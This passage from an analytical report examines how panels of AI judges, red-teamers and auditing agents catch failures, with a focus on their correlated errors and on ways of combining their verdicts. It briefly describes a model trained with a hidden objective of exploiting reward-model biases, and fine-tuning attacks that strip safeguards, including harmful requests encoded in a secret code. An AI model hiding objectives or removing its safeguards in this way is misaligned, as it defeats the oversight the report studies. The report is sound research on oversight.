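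For catching failures, the right-or-wrong count of about two is the most relevant of the three numbers, because a panel either flags a failure or passes it. The match to the spread of human answers is more useful to a company that wants its panel to reflect how differently people react to a rude comment. That number is higher, but it has nearly reached its limit. Doubling the panel from 32 to 64 judges would raise it by at most 0.12 on the language-inference tasks if the new judges resemble the present ones. Swapping one or two judges for less similar ones helped small panels more.

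### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of this overlap in the answers of more than 350 models. In data from Helm, a Stanford project that compares language models, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger collection from Hugging Face, with 349 models and more answer choices per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

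Unlike φ, these percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often they fail on the same question. Random picking is also a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A pass-or-fail review has only one possible wrong answer for each case, so an organization should measure how often its overseers fail on the same cases.

Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did models with the same underlying architecture or a similar size. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Mixing suppliers may not solve the problem, because Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more similar errors even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. *Great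 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

Mixing model families did little to reduce the correlation between judges in Kohli's panel. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44 and the two Meta models about the same, while the average across families was 0.39. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking every judge to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69%. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference.

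Shared errors matter most when the overseer resembles the system it oversees. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself, and adding more judges that make the same mistake can't expose it.

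### What panels are still good for

Kohli acknowledges that panels usually beat the average judge. Verga and colleagues (2024) reported that groups of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges, and Kohli's own results are compatible with that. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel scored 72%. In the 32-judge study, the majority vote beat the average member by 2 to 5 points on each language-inference task but beat the best member on only one.

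The average is the fairer comparison for an organization that cannot tell which judge is best. A judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 judges on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI, so anyone who had picked a single judge by MNLI score would have passed over the best judge for AlphaNLI. A panel protects against such a bad pick. An organization that has tested its judges on planted failures needs this protection less, because it knows more about which judges are good at which tasks.

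Panels also even out differences in strictness. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three AI judges passed 64%, 54% and 42% of the statements they checked. Whichever judge the researchers removed, the remaining two often disagreed, which the researchers take as evidence that all three are worth keeping. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a coin toss would also break ties and the test compares the smaller panels with the full panel's verdicts rather than with the truth. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models were less biased than single judges were on average when rating the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Two judges were enough for an improvement, and going beyond three added little.

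Repeating the same judge is easier to set up, and it should remove random noise, such as verdicts that change between runs. The benefit depends on how much of the judge's error is random. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from individual models on an adversarial test with 419 pairs of responses. For models in the Qwen3 family, the errors of repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so five verdicts were worth at most about 1.05 independent ones. For the MiniMax family, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, so five verdicts were worth 1.3 or 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, which means it judged about eight more pairs correctly with five times the computation.

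Yang and colleagues also show that the correlation between judges' errors can be used to predict how much extra votes will help. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that included the measured correlation were typically off by less than one. An organization can therefore run a few judges on a few hundred cases with known answers, measure how much their errors overlap, and estimate what a bigger panel of the same kind would add before paying for it.

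### Panels that look for failures

Most of this evidence comes from language inference, and Kohli cautions that errors may overlap to a different degree in work such as code review. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to oversight. Fourteen AI models, the newest from the Gemini 2.5 generation, checked feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't there.

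Most of the checkers accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes out of 14 were enough to reject feedback, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

If each of the 14 checkers had caught 25% of the failures independently, 48% of the failures would have received at least four votes, and only 4% would have received votes from at least half the checkers. The real panel did worse under the four-vote rule, catching less than a third of the failures, and better under the majority vote, catching around a fifth. Shared errors would produce both differences.

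One checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than the panel did under either rule, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback with 75 failures, it would catch 40 failures and raise 150 false alarms. The panel with the four-vote rule would catch 23 failures and raise 42 false alarms, using 14 times as many judgments. The choice depends on whether catching 17 more failures is worth 108 more false alarms to whoever follows up the flags.

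## What one more searcher adds when the failures are unknown

The case for adding people or models is stronger in searching than in judging, because only one searcher needs to find a given failure. Each addition still costs money, and somebody has to separate the new failures from duplicates and mistaken reports.

### The discovery curve

The calculation for transcript reviewers under the any-flag rule also works for searchers. If a system contains N failures, and each of *n* searchers finds any given one with probability L, independently of the others, the expected number found is

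found = N × (1 − (1 − L)ⁿ)

The *n*th searcher adds N × L × (1 − L)ⁿ⁻¹ new failures, 1 − L times as many as the previous searcher added. If L is 0.31, one searcher finds 31% of the failures, two together find 52%, three 67%, five 84% and ten 98%.

The figure of 0.31 comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which fitted this curve to 11 studies of software interfaces. In five, experimenters watched test users run into problems, and in the other six, evaluators checked the interface against established principles. Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the average interface had about 41 problems.

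L depended heavily on the evaluators' expertise. Three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system. L was 0.21 for people with no special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. The curve for the untrained group levelled off at 12 problems, and the other two levelled off at 16. By these fits, it takes about seven untrained evaluators to find as many problems as one evaluator from the most expert group.

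Nielsen and Landauer also estimated when to stop adding evaluators. In their medium-large project, each evaluator costs $600 and each problem found saves $15,000. With 41 problems and L at 0.31, the sixteenth evaluator finds 0.049 new problems on average, worth about $730, and the seventeenth finds 0.034, worth about $500. The sixteenth is therefore the last evaluator who saves more than the $600 cost. The limit is nine for a small project, where each problem found saves $1,000, and 21 for a very large one, where each saves $200,000 and all costs double.

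The ratio of benefits to costs peaks much earlier, at about four evaluators, but it is a poor guide to when to stop, because going from four to 16 costs another $7,200 and finds about nine more problems, worth roughly $138,000. A better reason to stop early is that fixing the first problems changes the product and often creates new ones. Nielsen and Landauer therefore suggest checking several early versions lightly instead of one version exhaustively.

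### When some failures are much harder to find

The simple curve gives every failure the same chance of being found. Suppose instead that a system has 300 failures, and each searcher finds 100 of them with probability 1/2, another 100 with probability 1/20, and the last 100 with probability 1/200.

| Searchers | Easy failures found (1/2) | Harder ones (1/20) | Rare ones (1/200) | Total | Total if all 300 had the average chance |
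|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 10 | 1 | 86 | 101 |
| 5 | 97 | 23 | 2 | 122 | 192 |
| 20 | 100 | 64 | 10 | 174 | 295 |
| 50 | 100 | 92 | 22 | 214 | 300 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 263 | 300 |

After 50 searchers, the next one adds less than one new failure on average, even though 86 remain undiscovered, nearly all of them rare. An organization that tracks only how many new failures turn up could easily conclude that it had found almost everything.

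Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but argued that a single curve would still work because independent random processes of this type (Poisson processes) add up to another of the same type. That holds for the total number of sightings, including repeats, but not for the number of distinct problems, because the easy ones run out first and the average chance of finding those that remain keeps falling. Their curves fitted well over the first 15 or so evaluators, but the rare problems matter most after that.

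Their formula for estimating N from the first two evaluators is algebraically the same as capture-recapture, and it also underestimates the total. In the mixed example, it would give 122 instead of 300. If the 41 problems in the medium-large project were an equal mix of these three kinds, the last evaluator worth paying for would be about the 116th, compared with the 26th if every problem had the average chance of being found.

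A simpler check, which doesn't require fitting a curve, is to divide the number of failures that exactly one searcher found by the number of searchers. The result is the number of failures the last searcher added, averaged over every order in which the searchers could have joined. In the study of an office suite, 15 test users revealed 145 problems, 76 of which only one user found. The fifteenth user therefore added about five problems on average, whereas the fitted curve implies 3.3.

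*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment by Schneider and colleagues that gives a sense of how much less extra teams can find when some defects are harder to find than others. Nine teams of three graduate students inspected the same document. The average team found 35% of the defects, and all nine together found 78%. If each team had found every defect with the same 35% chance, nine teams would have found about 98%, and four would have been enough to reach 78%.

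Chances of success in AI red-teaming can be far more unequal than those in the table. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges for language models. Attempts succeeded 28% of the time on the easiest challenge and 0.03% of the time on the hardest. If attempts were independent, it would take about two tries to have an even chance of succeeding at least once on the easiest challenge, and about 2,300 on the hardest. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures or repeat them, but a few dozen more tries would probably still make little difference on the hardest challenge.

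### Speed is cheap and new finds are expensive

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this problem using fuzzers, which look for inputs that crash software. They analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines again, perhaps doubling it.

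In the mixed example, two searchers find 86 failures, 20 find 174 and 200 find 263, so each tenfold increase adds about 90. This is because each increase brings within reach another group of rarer failures, ten times harder to find than the last group. If failures are spread evenly across many levels of difficulty, the number found rises with the logarithm of the effort.

The two halves of this law rest on different kinds of evidence. Böhme and Falk divided the times at which single fuzzing runs found things by the number of machines, rather than running hundreds of machines side by side. They assumed that the machines shared everything instantly and without overhead, and the proportional gain in speed follows directly from that assumption. The exponential growth in machines needed for new finds reflects an observed slowdown in discoveries, and coordination overhead would only increase the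 number needed.

On some programs, the search did worse than the law predicts. On Wireshark, a tool for examining network traffic, 64 machines reached no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, progress sped up again late in the search, so a plateau doesn't always mean that the search can't find more.

A fuzzer picks its inputs partly at random, without information about what a bug looks like, while a person can reason about where to look next. The law therefore probably applies better to repeated runs of one automated searcher than to a varied team of people. With such a searcher, an organization that needs to find the usual failures before a release can do so by adding machines, but it should expect to spend much more to find failures that the searcher has never found.

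### What the bug bounties can and cannot show

The study of 35 bug bounty programs on HackerOne by Maillart and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Across programs, the number of rewarded bugs grew with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a program with twice the researchers had about 2.14 times the rewarded bugs. If this were a discovery curve, it would mean that each new researcher adds more than the last.

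But the figure compares different programs and doesn't follow one program as researchers join it. Suppose one company's software has 100 findable flaws and attracts 50 researchers, while another's has 1,000 and attracts 500. The second program could have both more researchers and more reported flaws even if the last 20 researchers in each program found nothing new. Large, well-known or generous programs plausibly attract more researchers and have more flaws to report.

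Individual researchers' returns fell sharply within a program. The chance of reaching a *k*th find fell roughly as *k* to the power −1.85, which makes a tenth find about 70 times less likely than a first. Maillart and colleagues infer that each person has a particular set of skills, and that once they have found what those skills allow, further finds require someone new. But the study did not observe how much time anyone spent, so some researchers may have stopped because another program offered easier money.

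A regression in the study that allowed for fixed differences between programs also found that a program's monthly reports fell by nearly four with each month after its launch. This fits a shrinking supply of easy bugs, but researchers were also leaving, and each newly launched program was associated with about one fewer monthly report at an existing one. The study doesn't measure how much one more researcher adds within a single program, and because its data cover only rewarded reports, it doesn't show how often newcomers submitted bugs that others had already found.

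Security testers working on the same target give more direct evidence of variety in what searchers find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the human testers found between 3 and 13 vulnerabilities each and 49 different ones together, so even the best tester missed almost three-quarters of them. Most of the testers found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

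### More AI models, or more runs of one

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for faults in benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to measure AI systems. Experts had already revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks, and the researchers divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five models then audited all 50 tasks without seeing the revisions.

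| Arrangement | Issues identified exactly, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 |
| Any of the five models | 20 |
| At least two of the five | 15 |
| At least three of the five | 11 |

If the five models had missed issues independently, they would have found about 23 together, so 20 is a good result. The nine judges, by contrast, were equivalent to about two independent ones. Requiring a majority would have discarded almost half of the five models' finds, leaving the group with fewer than its best member found alone.

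The extra finds cost little to compute, at $14.38 for the five audits compared with $5.98 for the best model alone. But the five audits produced 383 findings, including duplicates, compared with 66 from the best model. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to review the 272 that did not match an expert revision, and were left with five further groups of possible defects. If checking each finding took an hour, reviewing the pooled list would be the main expense.

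Tu and colleagues compared the five models with a single run of the best one. Several runs of that model would also have found more failures than one run did, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using different models.

In *HoF-Bench* (2026), Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues at the security firm AISLE tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 real vulnerabilities that the company's own AI systems had already discovered. Each model searched the relevant files four times and found 12 to 20 more of the vulnerabilities in four passes than in one.

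| Search | Vulnerabilities found, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Four passes of the best model | 65 |
| One pass from each of the four leading models | 68 (expected) |
| Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models | 70 |
| Four passes of all ten models | 84 |

At an equal number of passes, mixing four models found only about three more vulnerabilities than using the strongest model alone, even though the mix replaced three of that model's passes with passes of weaker ones. The researchers also chose the four models after seeing the results. The saving in money was larger, since the twelve passes of inexpensive models cost $66, compared with $128 for the best model's four.

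Forty passes still missed 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them in C code. This probably understates the shared blind spot in practice, because the test included only flaws that an AI system had already found, and because the researchers told the models which files to examine.

Repetition was less useful in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which ran AI models five times on identical JavaScript code. Of the 158 findings that matched those of a conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other reports, 80 appeared only once. More runs therefore added few known flaws but many unmatched reports. Some of those may be real, but an organization that counted distinct reports without confirming them could overestimate how many flaws the extra runs had found.

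The two studies' results probably differ because the flaws in one were harder to find. Simecek and colleagues describe the Snyk test as ten small samples of code, whereas their own study used heavily reviewed software such as OpenSSL and curl. Repeating a search is useful only for flaws that the model finds on some runs and misses on others, not for those it finds almost every time or never.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 configurations of models and settings on finding security flaws, running each configuration twice. Depending on the configuration, the average run found between 68% and 91% of what the two runs found together. All the configurations combined found 265 confirmed root causes, while the strongest found 160. Of the 265, 38 were found by only one model. This is evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that running all of them is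 the best use of a fixed budget, because the full collection used 48 runs and the strongest configuration used two.

In automated red-teaming, the number of attempts can also overstate how much has been tested. In *SIRAJ* (2025), which tests AI agents for harmful behaviour, a baseline method produced 30 test cases that covered fewer than seven distinct harmful outcomes on average. Asking the generating model to list possible outcomes before writing cases gave more variety in 15 outcomes than the baseline had in 30 cases. These results compare what the tests covered, not how many failures they exposed, but they show how quickly one unguided searcher can start repeating itself.

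### Substitutes and complements

A new searcher substitutes for the existing ones if it mostly finds failures they have found or soon would, and complements them if it finds failures they are unlikely to find. The same searcher can do either, depending on who is already searching.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models searched 12 parts of Windows for unknown bugs. With three equal instalments of budget, a version of Grok found 18 bugs, then 6, then 1. Applying Nielsen and Landauer's formula to the first two instalments gives an estimated total of 27, so Grok seemed to have found nearly everything. But a version of another model, Sol, found 116 for about the same money. Grok had been finding fewer bugs because it was running out of bugs that it could find. Across the campaigns, the number of functions inspected had practically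 no correlation with the number of bugs found, so Sol's advantage wasn't simply a matter of reading more code.

A fourth instalment for Grok would have been a substitute for the first three. Sol was at least a partial complement, because at least 91 of its 116 bugs were not among Grok's 25. Bug counts also leave out severity. A version of DeepSeek found only 19 bugs, but their estimated bounty value was $68,000, compared with $57,500 for Grok's 25, and DeepSeek cost about a twentieth as much.

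A new kind of searcher seems to have found many flaws in the Linux kernel that earlier ones missed, even though by 2026 people had been searching its code for decades with fuzzers and other tools. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives figures from a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities each, but version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and version 7.2 more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman hinted that better bug-finding tools were the cause, and several of the entries credit AI-assisted analysis. The count also depends on how readily the kernel's developers assign catalogue numbers.

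Then many people started using it. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* reports that the list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in two years. Most were solid, but researchers with similar tools kept sending the same ones, and the duplicates took up the maintainers' time. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Torvalds complaining of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". The first few people with an AI bug-finder complemented the existing searchers, but many of those who followed were substitutes for one another.

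People who differ from one another can also all miss a problem that a model catches. In the benchmark audit by Tu and colleagues, all five models detected that one task's reference solution dropped two samples without explanation, a problem the experts had not flagged. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution knew why the samples had to be removed and did not realize that the instructions never mentioned removing them. Any one of the five models would have been enough to catch this, while another expert with the same background might have missed it too.

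An organization can test which kind of searcher it needs before committing a large budget. Suppose five red-teamers have confirmed 40 failures, 15 of which were found by only one of them. Each red-teamer therefore found an average of 15 / 5 = 3 failures that the others missed, and a sixth with similar skills should add slightly fewer. If a trial of a different kind of searcher finds eight new confirmed failures for the same total cost as a sixth red-teamer, including the time spent checking reports, the different searcher is the better purchase. If the trial finds only one, the organization should hire the sixth red-teamer, provided that two or three more failures are worth the price.

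## Combining overseers' findings better

The cheapest change an organization can make is to keep the same overseers doing the same work and combine their answers differently. Sometimes a new voting threshold is enough. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the 14 AI checkers caught more invalid feedback under a four-vote rule than under a majority vote.

Giving better reviewers more weight is harder, because the organization first has to find out who they are. If it plants known failures in the work, it can directly measure how well each reviewer catches them. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979 and now a standard tool in crowdsourcing, estimates each reviewer's accuracy from the votes alone.

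### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Suppose three reviewers each read 1,000 suspicious transcripts, half of which contain a failure. Reviewer A catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the sound transcripts. Reviewers B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 40%, and all three make mistakes independently. The organization sees only the first two columns of this table.

| Who flags | Transcripts | Real failures among them | Chance of failure, first estimate | Chance of failure, final estimate |
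|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 170 | 162 | 98% | 95% |
| A and one other | 240 | 216 | 82% | 90% |
| A alone | 90 | 72 | 31% | 80% |
| B and C | 90 | 18 | 69% | 20% |
| B alone or C alone | 240 | 24 | 18% | 10% |
| Nobody | 170 | 8 | 2% | 5% |

The method has four steps:

1. Guess the true labels. A majority vote marks 500 transcripts as failures: the 170 that everyone flagged, the 240 that A and one other flagged, and the 90 that B and C flagged.
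2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates as if those guesses were correct. A flagged 410 of the 500 supposed failures (82%) and 90 of the 500 supposedly sound transcripts (18%). B and C each flagged 76% and 24%.
3. Re-estimate the labels. A flag from A multiplies the odds of a failure by 82/18, or 4.56, and a pass from B or C multiplies them by 24/76, or 0.316. A transcript that only A flagged starts at even odds and ends at 4.56 × 0.316 × 0.316 ≈ 0.45, which is a 31% chance.
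4. Go back to step 2, now counting that transcript as 31% of a failure, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In the sixth round, the estimate for transcripts that only A flagged rises above 50%. The estimates eventually settle on the reviewers' true error rates. A agrees with each of the others on 58% of transcripts, while B and C agree with each other on only 52%. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, these agreement rates mean A must be the most accurate.

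The best rule for independent reviewers is then a weighted vote. A reviewer with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* gets the weight

log( d(1 − f) / ((1 − d)f) )

This is 4.4 for A and 0.8 for each of the others, so A always outvotes them. The organization catches 450 of the 500 failures, compared with 396 under a majority vote, and wrongly flags 50 sound transcripts instead of 104.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

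Suppose instead that B and C are the same AI model under two names. Each is as accurate as before, but they always vote the same way. The majority vote therefore always matches theirs, so step 2 estimates that both are perfect and that A is barely better than chance, with 58% detection and 42% false alarms. Further rounds don't change these estimates. The method catches 300 failures, wrongly flags 200 sound transcripts and rates all of these flags as certain.

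No one can detect this mistake from the votes alone, because the three would produce the same table of votes if B and C really were perfect and A were that poor. Planting a few dozen failures would reveal it, since B and C would miss about 40% of them.

With more judges, the votes contain more information about which judges make the same mistakes. Balasubramanian and colleagues use this information in an Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. The model has two numbers for each judge, one for how readily it flags failures and one for how readily it flags sound cases. It also has a number for each pair of judges, for how strongly they tend to flag the same cases. A guess-and-re-estimate procedure like Dawid and Skene's fits these numbers to unlabelled votes. Three judges can produce only eight patterns of votes, too few to determine the ten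 numbers that even the simplest version needs, but six judges can produce 64.

If judges overlap in the same way on failures and on sound cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the overlap. If the overlap differs between the two kinds of case, agreement between two judges is itself evidence, so the best rule must also account for pairs of votes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges, in which a method has each judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges are independent. For one pattern of votes, the method assigns a 97% chance to a label whose true chance is 4%. The example is deliberately extreme, because two of the judges are wrong much more often than right and the pattern occurs in only about one case in 400.

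Their separation result, which compares the two approaches as the number of judges grows, is more general. Suppose that about 30% of judges flag each sound case. For three-quarters of failures, 90% of judges flag the case, but for the other quarter, something misleads the judges together and only 10% do. Each judge is then right 70% of the time on both sound cases and failures. A method that assumes independence treats a 10% flag rate as overwhelming evidence that the case is sound, so it misses a quarter of the failures, whether there are a hundred judges or a million. A method that accounts for how the judges' errors are correlated can recognize these failures, because 10% is well below the 30% expected for a sound case. With enough judges, it makes almost no mistakes.

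This works only if misleading failures produce different voting patterns from sound cases. Failures in a shared blind spot may produce the same patterns, in which case no way of combining the votes can find them.

### How much better weighting can recover

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their method with six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled cases per task.

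| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same overlap on both labels | Ising model, different overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are large for a change that needs no new judgments. They are also hard to reconcile with Kohli's study of a nine-judge panel, where established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and nine independent judges. The 11% came from the Dawid–Skene method on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. On MNLI it did worse than a majority vote (70.7% compared with 72.0%), probably because the judges' shared errors misled it, as B and C did above. Weighting the MNLI judges by their accuracy on labelled items gave 72.2%. A further method, which weighted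 judges using the measured correlations between them, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from nine judges whose votes are worth only about two independent ones. The separation result shows a way around this in principle, since a rule based on patterns of agreement can use information that a weighted vote discards. Kohli did not try an Ising model, so it is unclear whether the nine judges' votes contain such information.

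The best single judge, used alone, beat every combination method on three of Kohli's four tasks. The main results for the Ising model do not include it as a comparison. An organization with a few hundred labelled cases can test all of these options on the votes it already has and keep the one that catches the most failures at a tolerable false alarm rate.

### Choosing judges that overlap less

An organization can also change which judges are on the panel without enlarging it. The judges with the best individual records may not form the best panel, because they may all be good at the same cases. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges on four tasks, up to 3.4 million panels per task. In all eight combinations of task and panel size, some panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of top individual scorers.

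Li and colleagues found better panels without an exhaustive search, by starting with the top scorers and trying every way of replacing one or two of them. Choosing swaps for variety, while requiring some gain in accuracy, raised their measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Choosing swaps for accuracy raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points and still made the panel more varied. In the swaps for variety, the judges removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and last. The panel lost little accuracy from removing a strong judge because the strong judges had been duplicating one another.

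The accuracy gains are small, and luck probably accounts for part of them. Li and colleagues scored the panels on 1,000 items, so one percentage point is ten items. They used the same items to choose the panels, and the best of several thousand candidates will look better on those items than on new ones. An organization should therefore choose its panel on one set of labelled cases and check it on another. Once chosen and checked, the new panel needs no more judgments than the old one.

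### Pooling whole investigations

Investigators write reports, which are harder to combine than votes because someone has to read and compare them. Anthropic gave four human teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The teams received a sample of the training data and were later told one of the 52 odd behaviours the model had learned. They had to explain the root cause of the behaviour.

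In 2025, Anthropic gave an AI investigator the same puzzle. Single runs solved it 13% of the time, partly because the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When many agents investigated in parallel and a further layer combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so both figures may be higher than they would be on a new puzzle.

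The improvement is less surprising given how many runs were pooled. If each run succeeds independently 13% of the time, four runs have a 43% chance of including at least one correct answer, and ten runs have a 75% chance. Real runs probably overlap more than independent ones would, because they can get stuck on the same idea. Even so, the hard part of pooling may be recognizing the correct answer among several plausible wrong ones.

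*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found a larger increase. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and an attacker can use this to remove its safeguards. The researchers built eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones. An AI auditor read the training data, questioned the model before and after fine-tuning, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10. In the pooled version, a lead auditor received the final assessments from ten such audits, could open their full transcripts, and investigated further before giving its own score.

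| Arrangement | Attacks caught with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Ten audits and a lead auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| One audit with an extra tool | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |

Pooling helped most where the limit on false alarms was strictest. To avoid all false alarms, the threshold must be higher than every score given to a benign model, so one stray high score can greatly reduce the share of attacks caught. Single audits with every available tool caught 6.2% of attacks with no false alarms, but 56.2% when a 1% false-alarm rate was allowed. The ninefold improvement from 5.6% to 49.4% therefore depends heavily on a few audits that gave benign models high scores.

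In the table's last row, one audit with the extra tool did nearly as well as ten pooled audits without it, and slightly better when a 5% false alarm rate was acceptable. The tool ran a standard set of 330 harmful requests and let the auditor adapt them to the attack it suspected, for example by writing them in a secret code it had found in the training data.

A basic single audit cost about $1, so pooling ten would cost at least $10, still modest next to the average fine-tuning job at $120. But comparing ten audits with one doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the lead auditor, because averaging the scores of ten separate audits would also have smoothed out stray scores. The missing equal-cost baseline is ten separate audits with a simple average, or one audit with ten times the budget. The same question is open for the rise from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's puzzle.

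### Meetings and second looks

Human reviewers often pool their findings in a meeting. In a traditional software inspection, each reviewer studies a document alone before the team goes through it together. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, a 1995 draft by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, describes two AT&T studies with different results on how much the meeting adds. Lawrence Votta found that in 20 design inspections, teams first discovered only about 5% of the faults they reported at the meeting. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections, the average was 33%. Teams found nothing new in many of those meetings, but in some the share was as high as 80%.

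Part of the explanation may be that reviewers used the time differently. Some looked for faults while reading alone and met to report them, while others read only to become familiar with the code and searched for faults at the meeting. Discussion seems to have contributed less than you might infer from the 33%. In the code inspections with detailed enough notes, only 30% of the faults first found at a meeting came out of a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have found the others simply because they were looking again.

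McCarthy and colleagues tested this idea with 21 graduate students in teams of three, who inspected software specifications containing natural faults. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. Teams whose members searched alone both times found 46% of the known faults. Those who searched alone and then met found 23%, and those who only read at first and then searched together found 19%. The three approaches took roughly equal effort, which makes the comparison unusually useful. But it rests on just 13 inspections, and the researchers considered the data too thin for firm conclusions. It also counts only real faults, so it doesn't measure how well meetings weed out mistaken reports.

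Reviewing someone else's finding, along with the evidence for it, can be more productive than a general discussion. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. An AI agent then checked the same claims and presented its evidence wherever it disagreed with a specialist, who decided whether to change the label. After three such rounds, each with a stronger agent, accuracy reached 90.9%. Most of the known-answer claims were false ones that the researchers had planted, so this figure is closer to a detection rate for false claims than to a balanced measure of accuracy.

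The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling, because the specialists looked only at disputed claims. Huang and colleagues did not test how well the specialists would have done by spending that time on a second look of their own. The students' results suggest that a second look could have helped too, though it would not have supplied the documents the agents found.

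AI agents can also take the specialist's role. Huang and colleagues had three agents check the claims separately, then had each one decide between its own verdicts and another's. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited agent alone. When the two strongest agents were paired, the result was more accurate than either alone, so the audit did more than adopt the better agent's verdicts. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was limited by the evidence the two agents had already gathered, not by the auditor's skill at weighing it.

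The specialists' first round shows the same limit. The agent corrected the specialists on 22% of the claims with known answers and misled them on 3%. The specialist and the agent were both wrong on another 11%, and the audit corrected none of those errors.

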